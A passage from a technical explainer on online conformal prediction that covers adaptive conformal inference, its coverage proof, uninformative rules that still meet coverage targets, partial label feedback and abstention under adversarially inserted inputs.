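where err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, the values used below, a miss lowers α_t by 0.00475 and makes the next sets more cautious. A hit raises it by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

The level α_t can leave the range from 0 to 1. If it is negative, the threshold is infinite and the answer is {0,1}. If it is above 1, the answer is empty.

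These two conventions are enough to prove long-run coverage. When α_t is negative, the set cannot miss, so the next step is upwards. When α_t is above 1, the set always misses, so the next step is downwards. Each step is smaller than γ, so if α_1 starts between 0 and 1, α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ·(αT − number of misses).

Rearranging this and using the limits on α_{T+1}, we get

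|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows, so the share of misses approaches α. The result requires no assumptions about the data or the model, so it holds even if an opponent chooses every input and label.

If α_1 is also 5%, the bound is 191/T, so the share of misses is certain to be within one percentage point of 5% after 19,100 rounds. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 2,000 rounds but makes α_t fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adjusts the step size over time.

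Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, a numerical outcome, with a 90% coverage target. They measured coverage over moving two-year windows for four stocks, chosen from 12 because a fixed error level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, coverage under the fixed level fell during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance for all four stocks, and the method also performed well on the other eight.

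The guarantee is marginal, so it can hold even when coverage on a rare class is poor. To address this, a binary classifier can keep a separate level for each label and update it only when that label is the true one. The same proof then applies to each class, with T replaced by the number of examples of that class. If class 1 makes up 5% of the stream, its guarantee takes 20 times as many rounds to become as tight as the marginal one.

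### Meeting the target with useless answers

Long-run coverage can be exactly right even if the answers carry no information. Suppose all the calibration scores are below 0.3, but after a shift the model gives each label a probability of 50% for every input, so both labels score 0.5. Any finite threshold then gives an empty answer. Misses lower α_t until it is negative, and the answer becomes {0,1}. After 19 hits, α_t is zero or higher again and the next answer is empty. From then on, the classifier repeats a cycle of one empty answer and 19 two-label answers, so its coverage is 95%.

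If the shift makes the model confidently wrong instead, the cycle contains 19 two-label answers and one single-label answer, which is wrong. Coverage is still 95%, although the single-label answers are all wrong.

Recalibrating on recent examples doesn't solve the problem in the first case. All the scores are now 0.5, so the classifier correctly answers {0,1} every time. But it never misses, so α_t keeps rising and passes 1 after about 3,800 rounds. The classifier then has to give an empty answer in one round in 20 to bring its coverage down to 95%. A user who wants only a minimum level of coverage can replace these empty answers with {0,1}.

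*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) shows that a rule that ignores the data and sometimes outputs both labels and sometimes neither, like the one described earlier, also meets the long-run coverage target. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a rule as a baseline to check its coverage measurements. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that meeting the long-run target doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time, or informative sets.

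One remedy is to limit regret as well. Regret is the rule's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight, where the loss measures how far each threshold is from the true label's score. If the true label always has the same score, a fixed threshold at that score has no loss, but the data-blind rule's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Requiring the average regret to shrink to zero therefore rules out the data-blind rule.

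### The cost when nothing shifts

A user rarely knows in advance whether the distribution will change. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies the downside of guarding against a shift when none occurs. Adaptive conformal inference moves its threshold at every update, even when the threshold is already right, so coverage keeps fluctuating.

Part of this drawback is unavoidable. An ideal classifier, with exactly 95% coverage, makes 500 errors in 10,000 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 must always stay within 20 errors of that average, but the ideal classifier falls outside this range about 36% of the time. A method therefore has to depart from the best threshold at times to guarantee that it stays within the range.

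Gui and colleagues consider methods whose share of errors after T rounds must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of α for every possible sequence, so a larger β means a tighter limit. For data drawn independently from one distribution, they add up the distance between coverage and the target in each round. The smallest total that a method can guarantee is of order √T for β up to 1/2, the same as for split conformal prediction, and of order T^β for larger β. A limit no tighter than the natural variation in the number of errors therefore doesn't worsen the rate.

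The method achieves these rates by running ordinary split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the limit requires it. The label is still unknown at that point, so only {0,1} is certain to avoid an error and only the empty set is certain to cause one. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps is less efficient, with a total of order T^(3/4) at β = 1/2, compared with √T for this method.

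### When most true labels stay hidden

Adaptive conformal inference needs the true label after every answer. A clinic may learn that label only for patients it refers to a specialist. If it refers only those with a two-label answer, every label it sees counts as a hit, because {0,1} always contains the true label. The method would keep shrinking its sets without ever correcting for its mistakes on other patients.

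*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) avoids this bias by choosing at random which cases to check. In each round, the method either returns a prediction set or obtains the true label, but never both, so it receives no feedback on the sets it returns. To form a set, it chooses a threshold m from a finite list and includes every label whose probability is within m of the highest. With two labels, m = 0 gives only the more likely label (unless the two tie), and m = 1 always gives both.

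When the method receives a true label, it computes the reward that every threshold on the list would have received. The reward is 1 − m(1 − β) if the threshold's set contains the label and 0 otherwise, where β is a coverage level set by the user. For β = 95%, the reward for a correct set is 1 at m = 0 and 0.95 at m = 1. The method scales up the rewards from checked rounds to account for the unchecked ones, and picks thresholds with high estimated rewards more often.

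The coverage guarantee follows from a bound on regret, the amount by which the method's total reward falls short of the best fixed threshold's. Always answering {0,1} would earn β in every round, so the method's expected total reward is at least βT minus the regret bound. A round can earn at most 1, and only if the set contains the true label, so the expected share of rounds in which the set contains the true label is at least β − (regret bound)/T.

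If the method checks a fraction T^(−1/3) of the T rounds, the shortfall is of order T^(−1/3). Over a million rounds with ten thresholds and β = 95%, it checks about 10,000 cases, and the bound guarantees expected coverage of at least 91%, even if each check counts as a miss. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound guarantees only 55%. Skalse and colleagues assume that the sequence of inputs and labels is fixed in advance, so it can't depend on the method's answers. The guarantee also applies only to overall coverage, not to coverage within each class.

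### Abstaining when an adversary inserts inputs

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studies a learner that must answer 0, answer 1 or abstain while an adversary, such as a spammer, inserts any number of inputs among the genuine ones. The genuine inputs are independent draws from a distribution the learner doesn't know. A fixed rule from a known family, such as linear classifiers, determines every label, including those of the inserted inputs.

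The goal is to limit both the number of wrong labels on any input and the number of abstentions on genuine inputs. Abstentions on inserted inputs are not penalized, although the learner is never told which inputs were inserted. Without this allowance, an adversary could keep forcing errors even in very simple problems.

The simplest case is a single measurement with an unknown cut-off, above which every label is 1. The learner abstains between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1, and is certain of the label everywhere else, so it makes no errors. The t-th genuine input can fall in this gap only if it is the highest 0 or the lowest 1 among the first t, which has probability at most 2/t. The learner therefore abstains on fewer than 30 of a million genuine inputs on average, and inserted inputs can only narrow the gap.

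In more complex families, rules that agree on all past examples may disagree on most new inputs, so abstaining at every disagreement could mean abstaining nearly always. Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, combines many weak learners to decide when to abstain. For a family with Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d and any c between 0 and 1/3, it makes at most on the order of T^(3c) errors in T rounds. The expected number of abstentions on genuine inputs is at most on the order of d²·T^(1−c), ignoring logarithmic factors. At c = 1/4, both bounds grow as T^(3/4), so errors and abstentions on genuine inputs become a vanishing share of the rounds.

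Some trade-off between errors and abstentions is unavoidable. Yu and Blanchard prove that for one family of dimension 1 and any c between 0 and 1, an adversary can force every learner to average either at least T^c/32 errors or at least T^(1−c)/2 abstentions on genuine inputs over T rounds. With c = 1/2 and a million rounds, that means an average of at least 31 errors or 500 such abstentions.

These results hold for an adversary that plans its inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner's answers, AbstainBoost still works for linear classifiers and some other families, but it is an open question whether any method works for every family of finite dimension. A variant of AbstainBoost has nearly the same guarantees when the learner sees the true label only after predicting one instead of abstaining.

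The learner in this setting can't choose a coverage level for each class, and the assumption of a fixed labelling rule excludes noisy labels and posterior drift.
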